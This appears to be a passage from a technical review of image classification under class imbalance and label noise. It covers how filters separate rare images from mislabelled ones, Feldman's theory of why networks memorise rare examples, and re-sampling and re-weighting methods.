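If trucks make up 0.4% of a dataset, photographs of trucks lie in a low-probability region and so count as atypical by the formal definition, even though an ordinary photograph of a truck is typical of its class. An image can be unusual for its class, or belong to a rare class, without both being true.

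Seedat et al. created atypical images for their benchmark by shifting photographs partly out of the frame or magnifying them, so they tested unusual images, not rare classes. The 13 scoring methods found uniformly mislabelled images and distant outliers much more easily than atypical images or labelling errors that depended on the image. None of the scores can show which type of hardness a dataset contains.

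### Difficulty within a class

Averages over a class hide differences between its members. Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, looked for hard images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. As a network trains, its internal representations of a class's images first move closer together and later spread out. The researchers counted an image as hard if the network misclassified it when this reversal happened.

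Easy images outnumbered hard ones by 13 to 1 on MNIST and 6 to 1 on the other two datasets. This resembles class imbalance, but a shortage of examples was probably not the main problem for hard images. On MNIST, adding 3,250 easy training images raised accuracy on easy test images from 47% to 80%, while adding 5,000 hard ones raised accuracy on hard test images only from 17% to 24%.

Networks trained only on hard MNIST images classified about half of the easy test images correctly, but those trained only on easy images classified about 15% of the hard ones correctly.

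A class's share of hard images correlated above 0.9 with its error rate, on every dataset and with all three methods the researchers used to find hard images. This is partly circular, because they mainly defined hard images as those a network gets wrong during training, and they searched for them in the training and test sets together. The difference in how accuracy grew is better evidence that hard images are not simply scarce ones.

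Pukowski and Lu also argue that an image in a sparsely populated region of the data can be easy to classify if the boundary between classes is simple there. This may be why some rare classes, such as the ImageNet-LT class with 150 images, are not difficult. Earlier research on "small disjuncts", which are small, separate subgroups within a class, suggested that class imbalance does harm mainly when such subgroups are also present.

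Frequent classes contain subgroups of this kind too. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a class of cars with many blue ones and few red or green ones. Giving the whole class extra weight would favour the blue cars as much as the others. In their CIFAR-100-LT runs at an imbalance ratio of 200, the frequent classes contained more hard images than the medium or rare classes for almost all of training, although hard images made up a larger share of the rare classes.

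Reducing the weight of a frequent class therefore also reduces the weight of many hard images. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Re-Balancing Strategy for Class-Imbalanced Classification Based on Instance Difficulty* that this makes those images harder to learn and lowers overall performance. They instead show the network the images it learns slowly more often, whatever their class, and report better results than earlier methods that rebalance whole classes. This works best if the slowly learned images are worth learning, but mislabelled images are also learned slowly.

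## Can rare examples be told apart from mislabelled ones?

Rare examples can only partly be told apart from mislabelled ones. A network learns both late, with high loss and low confidence. Many methods for cleaning a dataset discard such images, so on imbalanced data they remove correctly labelled rare images along with the errors. Researchers have found signals that separate the two better, such as how far an image lies from others with the same label and how soon the network forgets it. These signals work best on artificial label errors and worst on classes that are both rare and badly labelled.

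### What ordinary filters throw away

Forouzesh and Thiran compared seven filters on their subsampled Tiny ImageNet. They had replaced up to 40% of the labels in each class, so they knew which of the 31,000 labels were wrong (about 6,200). For each filter, they counted how many wrong labels it removed and how many correctly labelled images from level-4 classes it kept. Only about 800 of the 1,000 images at level 4 were correctly labelled. They then trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network, on the images that each filter kept.

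| What the filter uses | Images kept | Wrong labels removed | Correct level-4 images kept | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, median cut | 15,500 | 69% | 3% | 25.83% |
| Accuracy over training, median cut | 15,700 | 88% | 0.3% | 25.34% |
| Area under the margin, median cut | 15,500 | 86% | 0.1% | 23.85% |
| Loss, Gaussian mixture | 29,100 | 10% | 57% | 31.08% |
| Loss summed over training, Gaussian mixture | 25,600 | 52% | 12% | 30.27% |
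| Mismatch with the label and adaptive centroid distance, Gaussian mixture | 18,400 | 30% | 73% | 32.11% |
| Accuracy over training and static centroid distance, Gaussian mixture (their own) | 25,700 | 46% | 61% | 34.88% |

Cutting at the median discards half of the images, although only a fifth are mislabelled. Discarding half at random would have kept about 400 of the 800 level-4 images. Cutting by loss kept about 24 of them, by accuracy over training about two, and by area under the margin about one.

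A Gaussian mixture doesn't have to discard half the images. It treats the measurements as coming from a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters, estimates the position and spread of each, and assigns every image to the cluster most likely to have produced it. But the choice of measurement still matters. The mixture fitted to the loss discarded only 1,900 images, but about 340 of them were correctly labelled level-4 images. Such images make up less than 3% of the dataset but 18% of what the filter removed.

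The filter with the second-best test accuracy raised the share of wrong labels from 20% to 23%, but it kept the most level-4 images. Keeping rare images therefore seems to have mattered more here than removing wrong labels, which fits the idea that a network has to memorise some rare examples to recognise others like them.

Forouzesh and Thiran do not report the accuracy of a network trained on all 31,000 images, so the table doesn't show whether filtering helps. The closest substitute is the filter that kept 29,100 images, which their method beat by 3.8 points. They also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the source of Tiny ImageNet, so these accuracies don't show how well a network learns the rare classes from scratch.

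### Distance from the class centre

Forouzesh and Thiran's own filter uses a new measure, static centroid distance. To compute it, they train a network on the whole noisy dataset and stop at the first epoch in which it agrees with at least half of the training labels. They take the feature vector $h(x_i)$ of every image and average the vectors of all images that carry the same label, whether the label is right or wrong. The average for label $c$ is its centroid $o_c$. The static centroid distance of an image is the ordinary straight-line distance from its features to the centroid of its label $c_i$:

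$$\mathrm{SCD}_i = \lVert h(x_i) - o_{c_i}\rVert,\qquad o_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{j\in S_c} h(x_j),$$

where $S_c$ is the set of images labelled $c$.

In their plots, this distance rose with a class's noise rate but not with its hardness level. Every other measure they tried moved in the same direction for noise as for at least one kind of hardness. Their explanation is that the features of a class's images move closer together during training, even when the class is hard, because the images look alike. A photograph of a cat labelled "school bus" does not look like a school bus, so its features tend to stay apart from those of the correctly labelled images.

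They measure the distance halfway through training because the gap between hard and mislabelled images was largest then. Later the network memorises the wrong labels, which probably pulls the mislabelled images towards the wrong centroid.

An older measure, adaptive centroid distance, uses the network's own predictions to choose which images to average. This works badly for a rare class, because a network that hasn't learned the class hardly ever predicts it. Forouzesh and Thiran tested the adaptive and static distances in otherwise identical filters. With the adaptive distance, the filter removed 69% of the wrong labels but kept only 0.9% of the correctly labelled level-4 images. With the static distance, it removed 58% and kept 47%.

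The static centroid also has a weakness in small classes. In the noisiest group, mislabelled images make up about a fifth of a level-0 class but four-fifths of a level-4 class. Suppose that the average features of different classes lie at right angles to each other, at distance 1 from the overall average, and that there is no variation within classes. In the level-0 class, a correctly labelled image is 0.20 from the centroid and a mislabelled one is 1.28. In the level-4 class, the distances are 0.81 and 1.02, because the mislabelled images have pulled the centroid most of the way to the overall average. Natural variation between images could easily hide a difference that small.

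Static centroid distance does not pick out the easy images well, but accuracy over training does, so the filter uses both. A Gaussian mixture sorts the images into three clusters using these two values. Easy images have high accuracy and a short distance, mislabelled images have low accuracy and a long distance, and hard images lie in between. The filter discards only the mislabelled cluster. When Forouzesh and Thiran used two clusters, many hard images ended up with the mislabelled ones. They could see this only because they had created the dataset and knew the correct label for every image.

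The exact recall figures are uncertain because they differ between two comparisons on the same kind of dataset. In the main comparison, the new filter kept 61% of the correct level-4 images and removed 46% of the wrong labels. In the second, it kept 47% and removed 58%. The filter based on adaptive centroid distance kept 73% of the correct level-4 images in one comparison and 19% in the other. The new filter's main figures are also slightly inconsistent. It discarded 5,300 images, of which 44% were mislabelled, but that is about 38% of all the wrong labels rather than 46%.

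A fairer comparison would have each filter discard the same number of images. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, tested this with Gaussian mixture filters on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 images corrupted, increasing the number of clusters from two to three to four raised the share of clean images that the filter discarded from 10% to 30% to 33%. When all three versions discarded the same number of images, about 33.5% of the discarded images were corrupted in each case. A redesign that added a Euclidean distance and an extra cluster to protect hard images also lost its apparent advantage. At a corruption rate of 40%, however, differences in quality remained.

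Forouzesh and Thiran did not match the number of images each filter discarded, but two of their filters discarded nearly the same number. The mixture on summed loss discarded 5,400 images and kept 12% of the correctly labelled level-4 images. Their own filter discarded 5,300 and kept 61%, though it caught slightly fewer wrong labels (46% against 52%). So the advantage for rare images in this pair does not come from discarding fewer images.

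The filter was also tested on two datasets with real human labelling errors. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by online workers, it reached 89.9% test accuracy, against 89.4% for the next best filter. On Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs, its lead was 0.05 points, well within the variation between runs. Neither dataset has rare classes, so these results do not show whether the filter protects them.

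Real errors also include images that look like their wrong label, such as an image of an airplane over a large stretch of sea labelled "ship", an example from *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025). The paper used artificial errors that depend on the image's content. Of the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images that the network learned early, 54% were closer to the centre of their wrong class than to that of their true class, compared with 5% of the other mislabelled images. A filter based on distance would tend to keep images close to the centre of their wrong class.

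These early-learned errors also do the most harm. Yuan and colleagues split 20,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images into five groups by the order in which a network had learned them, added each group to the same 30,000 clean images, and trained a new network on each mixture. Test accuracy was lowest with the earliest-learned group. They therefore check the early-learned images again with the network from a later epoch, and discard those it confidently assigns to a different class from their label. On CIFAR-100 with 40% random errors, this gave 72.8% accuracy, against 67.7% for the best competing method. They warn that on long-tailed data the check could discard correctly labelled images from rare classes, because a network may confidently misclassify them as a frequent class.

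### How soon the network forgets an image

Maini and colleagues measure how soon a network forgets an image after learning it. They split the training set at random into halves A and B, train a network until it classifies all of A as labelled, and then continue training it on B alone. After each epoch on B, they check its predictions for the images in A. An image's second-split forgetting time is the epoch from which the network never predicts the image's label again. For example, if the prediction matches the label after epochs 1, 2 and 4 but after no others, the forgetting time is 5.

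If a dog in half A is labelled "cat", training on the many correctly labelled dogs in half B pushes the network's prediction for that image back towards "dog". An unusual image with a correct label has few or no counterparts in B, so training on B changes its prediction little and the network forgets it slowly.

Maini and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Each image is a list of $d$ numbers equal to its group's average plus random noise. Each group's average is $\mu$ in $k$ positions that no other group uses and 0 everywhere else. Half A contains two large groups with opposite labels, one mislabelled image from the first group, and one image from a rare group. Half B contains only the two large groups.

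After $T$ epochs on A, the classifier fits both odd images, each with a margin $y\,w\cdot x$ of about $\log T$. Training on B then adds a positive multiple $\beta_j$ of $y_j x_j$ to the weights for each image $j$ in B. The margins of the two odd images become

$$m_{\text{mislabelled}} \approx \log T - k\mu^2 B_1 + \text{noise},\qquad m_{\text{rare}} \approx \log T + \text{noise},$$

where $B_1$ is the sum of $\beta_j$ over the images of the first group. The mislabelled image shares its $k$ positions with that group but has the opposite label, so learning the group lowers its margin. The rare image shares no positions with anything in B, so only noise changes its margin.

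The separation is clearest when $k\mu^2B_1 = 2\log T$. The mislabelled image then has a margin of about $-\log T$, so the classifier predicts its true class, while the rare image has a margin of about $+\log T$. If the group averages occupy a fixed fraction of the $d$ positions, the chance that noise spoils this separation shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. The proof requires $d$ to be larger than the square of the number of images.

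With unlimited training on B, the classifier forgets the rare image too, and its prediction for that image becomes a random guess. The method therefore separates rare from mislabelled images only for a limited period of training. Images from a large group with a weak signal stay correctly classified, because B contains others like them.

Maini and colleagues tested how well forgetting finds labelling errors by giving a random wrong label to 10% of the images in several datasets, including Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

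| Measure | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Accuracy over training on A | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Confidence in the label over training on A | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

The combined score did best on all three datasets. Forgetting time did better than learning time on all three, but average confidence did slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and accuracy over training did better than forgetting time on CIFAR-100. These datasets are balanced, so a high score doesn't mean that a filter would keep rare images.

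In the experiment with CIFAR-100 subclasses, forgetting time, unlike learning time, depended little on subclass size, so a filter that discards quickly forgotten images should not single out the rare subclasses. But that experiment had no added label errors. Maini and colleagues combined rare and mislabelled examples only in artificial data made of random numbers, where the network forgot the mislabelled ones first.

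They also discarded growing numbers of CIFAR-10 training images, chosen at random, by latest learning time or by earliest forgetting time, and retrained the network each time. When the data contained wrong labels, discarding the earliest-forgotten images improved test accuracy, but discarding the latest-learned images worked little better than random removal. On clean data, removing the latest-learned images lowered test accuracy more than random removal did, and removing the earliest-forgotten images lowered it less. The late-learned images must therefore include many that are useful for training.

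Forgetting time works particularly well on poor synthetic data. Maini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-like images from two generators. Removing the images forgotten earliest raised accuracy on real test images by up to 10 points for the weaker generator and by less than 2 for the better one. In this experiment they trained the second stage on real CIFAR-10 images, so the method used clean data that wouldn't be available when filtering a noisy dataset.

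The method depends on the learning rate of the second stage. A large network learns B without forgetting A if the rate is very low, and forgets everything if it is very high. For CIFAR-100, Maini and colleagues had to make the rate ten times lower than in the first stage. With a suitable rate, the forgetting times of individual images had a correlation of 0.81 between random seeds, much higher than that of learning times.

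A more serious limit is that forgetting time tends to miss mislabelled images whose true group is rare. If someone labels one of the few trucks in a dataset as a car, B contains hardly any trucks to correct the prediction. Maini and colleagues found in their artificial data that the network forgot such errors about as slowly as it forgot correctly labelled rare examples. Forgetting time can still catch a car mislabelled as a truck when trucks are rare.

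Forgetting may also work less well when whole classes are rare. The 20 labels in the subclass experiment were all equally common. If a label is rare, most batches from B lower its logit, which could make the network forget correctly labelled images of that class sooner. Halving the data also hurts a class with only five images.

### Trends instead of levels

Other methods use how a network's predictions change during training, rather than the size of its loss. In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the images. They compared correctly labelled dogs that had a high loss with cats mislabelled "dog" whose loss was just as high. For the dogs, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class, while for the cats, the probability of "cat" rose slightly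 faster than that of "dog".

After each epoch, the method records the gap between the probability of the given label and the probability of each other class. It then applies the Mann–Kendall test to each gap, comparing all pairs of epochs to check whether the later value is usually higher. An image passes only if every gap trends upward. Pan and colleagues add the images that pass to those an existing filter has already accepted.

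On CIFAR-100, adding this test to a Gaussian mixture fitted to the loss raised the share of correct labels kept from 69% to 82%, averaged over four types of noise, while the share of kept labels that were correct fell only from 97% to 95%. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose by 1.6 points on average, but by only 0.6 points for the strongest filter tested.

*Beyond Loss Values* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Hard but correctly labelled images and mislabelled images have overlapping losses, but the losses of the hard images fall steadily during training, while those of the mislabelled images change erratically.

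Pan and colleagues' explanation suggests that rare classes may be a problem. Early in training, correctly labelled images of a class share patterns, so their gradients add up and usually outweigh those from wrong labels. In a rare class, few images contribute to this sum. The network also lowers the probability of rare labels for all images in the first updates, so a correctly labelled rare image may not show a rising gap until much later. Pan and colleagues' main experiments include no deliberately rare classes.

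### Classes that are both rare and badly labelled

When label errors and imbalance occur together, even the size of a class becomes uncertain. A level-4 class in Forouzesh and Thiran's noisiest group has 25 images before relabelling and about 78 afterwards, so a method that counts labels would treat it as about three times as common as it is. TABASCO, a method discussed in *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026), addresses the case where wrong labels make a rare class look frequent. According to the review in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025), RCAL first learns features without labels, so wrong labels cannot distort them.

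Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) show in *CARE* that correcting more labels does not always help. They took CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10 and half of the training labels wrong, corrected the labels in three ways, and fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, on each version. Two corrections treated all classes alike and differed only in their settings. The third, their own method CARE, was stricter for rare classes.

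| Training labels | Share wrong | Frequent classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 0% | 86.2% | 84.9% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| Noisy, uncorrected | 50% | 79.6% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Same correction for all classes, first setting | 24% | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| Same correction for all classes, second setting | 25% | 77.0% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
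| CARE | 28% | 81.4% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

Treating all classes alike removed about half of the wrong labels but left accuracy unchanged in one setting and lowered it by 2.7 points in the other. CARE left slightly more wrong labels in total but raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare classes. Methods for imbalanced data give rare labels extra influence during training, so a wrong label in a rare class does more damage than one in a frequent class.

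For each image, CARE combines the existing label, CLIP's match between the image and the class names, and the prediction of a classifier trained on CLIP's image features. The two CLIP-based sources count only for their most probable classes, with a stricter cutoff for rare classes, so a rare label needs closer agreement. Because the match with class names doesn't depend on the noisy labels, it gives CARE evidence from outside the dataset, which filters based on loss, distance or forgetting lack.

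In real data, a large share of a rare class can be mislabelled even when the overall error rate is tiny. Hao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events*, worked with about 100,000 automatic emergency-braking events from the carmaker Li Auto, which annotators had labelled as justified, false or delayed at a ratio of about 50:1:1. The false and delayed labels were almost all correct, but about 1% of the events labelled as justified were really false or delayed. That is about 960 events, compared with roughly 3,850 correctly labelled false and delayed ones, so about one in five of the rare events had the wrong label.

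These are rare events with a frequent label, the kind of error that forgetting time tends to miss. Hao and colleagues use the quantity $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the label "justified", and average it over the epochs:

$$H^{(e)} = 0.95\,H^{(e-1)} + 0.05\,\bigl(1-p^{(e)}\bigr).$$

Averaging over epochs matters because the network may memorise a wrong label by the last epoch. In a comparison of 50 borderline events with 50 deliberately mislabelled ones, the two groups' distributions overlapped by 30.5% using the last epoch alone and by 5% using the average.

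To choose a threshold, they deliberately mislabel some known false and delayed events as justified and measure their $H$. They then discard every event labelled as justified whose $H$ is more than one standard deviation above the mean for these mislabelled events. This removes about 0.75% of the frequent class. At a setting that finds 90% of the delayed events, the share of "delayed" predictions that are correct rises from 56.5% to 60.1%, and for false events it rises from 55.3% to 59.7%. If the test labels have the same 1% error rate, some of the remaining predictions counted as mistakes are correct.

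The filter never discards examples from the two rare classes, so it cannot remove a rare event as a labelling error. This is safe only because experts had carefully checked the rare labels. Otherwise, the errors in those classes would stay in the training data.

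## Does a model have to memorise rare examples to generalise?

A network trained from scratch usually has to memorise some rare examples to reach its best accuracy, at least when the dataset is small for the variety it covers. Memorising an example here means getting its label right only because it was in the training set. If such examples are useful, discarding every example that is hard to learn will lower accuracy, as happened when Maini and colleagues removed the images learned last.

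### The long-tail theory

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. All members of a subpopulation have the same label. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and it often can't work out the label of one it has never seen.

Some subpopulations appear only once in a training set of $n$ examples. If such a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the data, fitting its single example improves test accuracy, because new members will appear at test time. If it is far rarer, the example is an outlier and fitting it barely helps. A learner can't tell these cases apart from one example, so to fit the useful examples it has to fit the outliers too.

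Feldman proved that the expected error of any learning algorithm is at least

$$\text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples not fitted}],\qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where opt is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The quantity $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appeared twice or more.

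Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and two equally likely labels. Half the examples come from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half from 500,000 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a million. On average, 184 of the more common subpopulations and 500 of the very rare ones appear exactly once. A subpopulation that appears once has an expected frequency of $\tau_1 \approx 0.00027$. A learner that guesses the labels of these 684 examples instead of fitting them gets half of them wrong, so its test error rises by $684 \times 0.00027 / 2 \approx 9$ percentage points. Nearly all of that increase comes from the 184 more common subpopulations. If every subpopulation had a frequency of one in a million, fitting none of the examples would raise test error by only 0.05 points.

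Memorisation is therefore worthwhile only if many subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman's main example is a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten balanced classes, failing to fit these single examples adds about 7 percentage points to an optimal error of 15%.

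No photograph in a test set is identical to one in the training set, so fitting a training image helps only if the model makes the same prediction on similar images. Feldman calls this coupling, and multiplies the added error from not fitting an example by the strength of the coupling. He proved that coupling is strong for certain linear classifiers when there are many more features than examples. He argued that neural networks should behave similarly, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

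### Measuring memorisation and influence

Feldman defines the memorisation score of training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid \text{trained without } i],$$

where $h$ is the trained classifier and the probability is over random choices in training, such as the initial weights. If 95% of networks trained with a photograph of a bee label it correctly, and 15% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.80. Averaged over a dataset, the score is practically equal to the gap between training and test accuracy. A network that fits its whole training set and gets 76% of test images right therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

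The influence score is the same difference measured on a test example. For training example $i$ and test example $j$, it is the chance that the model classifies $j$ correctly after training with $i$, minus the chance after training without $i$.

Computing these scores directly would mean retraining many times without each example, which takes millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, using 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 networks trained on any given image and about 1,200 did not. Comparing the two groups gives every image's score from the same runs, with a standard error below 0.02. Because each network trained on only 70% of the data, the scores are probably a little higher than they would be for the full dataset.

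### Removing the memorised examples

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% had a score of at least 0.3. Removing these ImageNet images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled or unrecognisable. But the difference is only 0.8 points, so most of the loss could come from having a smaller dataset.

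Influence scores are a more direct test of the theory, which predicts that single training images help a model classify particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
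| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as in the theory. Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of the overall drop came from the 888 affected test images, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

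This overstates the benefit for new data. Feldman and Zhang chose the training images by their effect on this test set, so the same images would probably matter less on a new one. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates across its training and test sets. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those came from different photographs that looked alike.

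They also tried a shortcut, keeping the lower layers of a network trained on all the data and retraining only the last layer on each subset. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, so most of the memorisation must take place in the lower layers, which had already been trained on every image. This fits earlier evidence that much of the over-fitting to rare classes happens in the features.

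### Rare subpopulations and rare classes

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have classes of equal or similar size, so the rare examples in these experiments are unusual members of ordinary classes, such as a bobsled seen from an odd angle. In a subsampled dataset, a whole class is rare. If it has five images, each may be the only one from its subpopulation, so the argument for memorising applies to most of the class.

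A balanced test set makes the argument stronger. Feldman weights each subpopulation by its frequency in the training data. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the smallest class of CIFAR-100-LT makes up 0.05% of the training images but 1% of the test images. Failing to fit one of its images therefore adds about 22 times as much error on the balanced test set as it would on data with the training frequencies, while failing to fit an image in the largest class adds about a fifth as much.

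Feldman also calculated how limiting memorisation affects a dataset made up of a large group and a small one. Both groups have ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies, but one has 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Capping every memorisation score at 0.5 raises the error by about 1.5 points on the large group and 3.5 points on the small one.

The theory omits other features of rare classes. In Feldman's examples, the label of an unseen subpopulation is equally likely to be any class, whereas a network trained on imbalanced data tends to predict frequent labels. Coupling is also likely to be weak for rare classes, since networks trained on CIFAR-10-LT fit nearly all of their rarest images and still misclassify many new ones. Memorising may be necessary for rare classes, but it is not enough because fitting a rare image does not reliably help the network classify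 new ones.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested rare classes more directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image an extra random label, which a network can predict only by recognising something about the individual image. A small added layer learned to predict these labels from the network's features, while a penalty changed the features to make those predictions fail. On ImageNet-LT, a vision transformer trained with the penalty no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes only sometimes rose.

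The result fits the theory, but the penalty may also have harmed small classes in another way. Knowing that an image belongs to a class of five narrows its random label to at most five possibilities, while knowing that it belongs to a class of 1,280 leaves up to 1,280. The penalty therefore discourages the network more strongly from recognising small classes than large ones, even through features that all their members share.

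### Does the cost hold for other models and larger datasets?

On the full ImageNet, the penalty raised the transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. When Becker and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if the subset was large. On CIFAR-100, it lowered test accuracy for both a convolutional network and a transformer. They argue that a network with plenty of data can rely on features shared across a class, while one with little data, if it can't memorise, learns features that the examples share by chance. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, a theoretical paper from 2025, reaches the compatible conclusion that a learner with more examples of a subpopulation can average out their noise and needs to memorise fewer details of each example.

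The network may still have relied on memorisation for its ImageNet gain. The penalty acted on the last layer, and the random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. When Becker and colleagues penalised all 12 layers, memorisation fell in every layer but test accuracy didn't improve.

Differential privacy, a constraint on how much any one example can affect a trained model, limits memorisation more strictly. Feldman cites networks that reached 82.7% accuracy on the house-number dataset SVHN with this constraint and 92.8% without it. Private training also adds random noise, so the limit on memorisation doesn't account for the whole ten-point gap.

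The evidence for pretrained models is less direct. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) predicted which text sequences a language model would memorise during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Removing the 1%, 5% or 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk substantially reduced memorisation, with almost no loss in the model's usefulness. But they counted a sequence as memorised if the model could reproduce 50 tokens of it word for word, and some of these sequences were easy for the model before fine-tuning. Feldman's theory is about atypical examples whose labels the model can't predict without memorising them. A closer test would be to fine-tune a pretrained image classifier with and without its memorised training images.

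### How stable are the scores?

The scores are fairly consistent across similar networks. In two sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 runs, about 82% of the high-influence pairs in each set also appeared in the other. Scores from four architectures agreed well too, especially when the networks had similar accuracy.

Memorisation scores depend on the rest of the dataset. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) computed scores for the same ten CIFAR-100 classes in training sets with 10, 20, 50 and 100 classes. The scores rose as they added classes, so an image's score from the full CIFAR-100 may be wrong for the same image in CIFAR-100-LT.

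Becker and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The score measures whether a network can predict an image's label from the other images, so two near-identical but otherwise unusual images can both have low scores even if the network memorises both. With Feldman and Zhang's 70% subsets, a network trained without one image still sees the other 70% of the time, so each would score about 0.3 instead of 1. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the scores and how well the added layer predicted each CIFAR-100 image's random label. The scores measure how much an image's label depends on having seen that image, whereas the added layer's predictions measure how much the features reveal about which image it is.

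### Memorised examples that are wrong

High memorisation scores don't separate useful rare images from errors. Feldman and Zhang found atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images among those with scores near 1. *Captured by Captions* (2025) reports a similar pattern in CLIP, the model that matches images with text. Examples with wrong captions had an average memorisation score of 0.586 on the paper's own scale, compared with 0.440 for clean ones.

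Feldman extended his theorem to noisy labels by multiplying the added error from not fitting a single example by a margin, which is the probability that its given label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. Fitting remains the best strategy while the margin is positive, even if many labels are wrong. In the noisiest level-4 classes of Forouzesh and Thiran, about 15 of 78 images have the right label. The rest come from 39 other classes, each supplying at most about 5% of the images. The given label is therefore the best guess for an image that resembles nothing else in the training set, with a margin of about 0.14. Fitting such an image would give about a seventh of the benefit of fitting a correctly labelled one.

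However, most of those mislabelled images come from larger classes, so they resemble other images. The rest of the dataset then provides evidence against their labels, and memorising them can only do harm. Some of the most damaging errors are not atypical, such as the early-learned ones that Yuan and colleagues studied.

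## How far do re-sampling and re-weighting help rare classes?

Re-sampling and re-weighting make the few images of a rare class count for more during training, without adding new ones. They help when the imbalance is mild or the rare classes still have a fair number of images. With only a handful of images per class, they often do more harm than good, and the benefit of re-weighting can disappear altogether if the network trains for long enough.

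### Over-sampling, under-sampling and class weights

Over-sampling shows the network images of rare classes more often. Balancing CIFAR-10-LT this way at an imbalance ratio of 100 would lengthen the epoch from 12,406 images to 50,000, with each of the 50 images in the smallest class shown 100 times. Under-sampling drops images of frequent classes instead. Cutting every class to 50 images would leave 500 in total, or 4% of the dataset.

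Inverse-frequency weighting leaves the images alone and multiplies the loss of each one by a weight. If there are $K$ classes and $n$ images, of which $n_c$ belong to class $c$, the weight is

$$w_c = \frac{n}{K\,n_c},$$

which is 24.8 for the smallest class of CIFAR-10-LT and 0.25 for the largest. Every class then has the same total weight.

Averaged over many batches, weighting and over-sampling have the same effect on the network, since showing an image 100 times as often is equivalent to multiplying its loss by 100. With weighting, however, most batches of 128 contain no image of the smallest class, and when one does appear, it carries about a sixth of the batch's total weight. That one image can change the update a lot, which makes training unstable.

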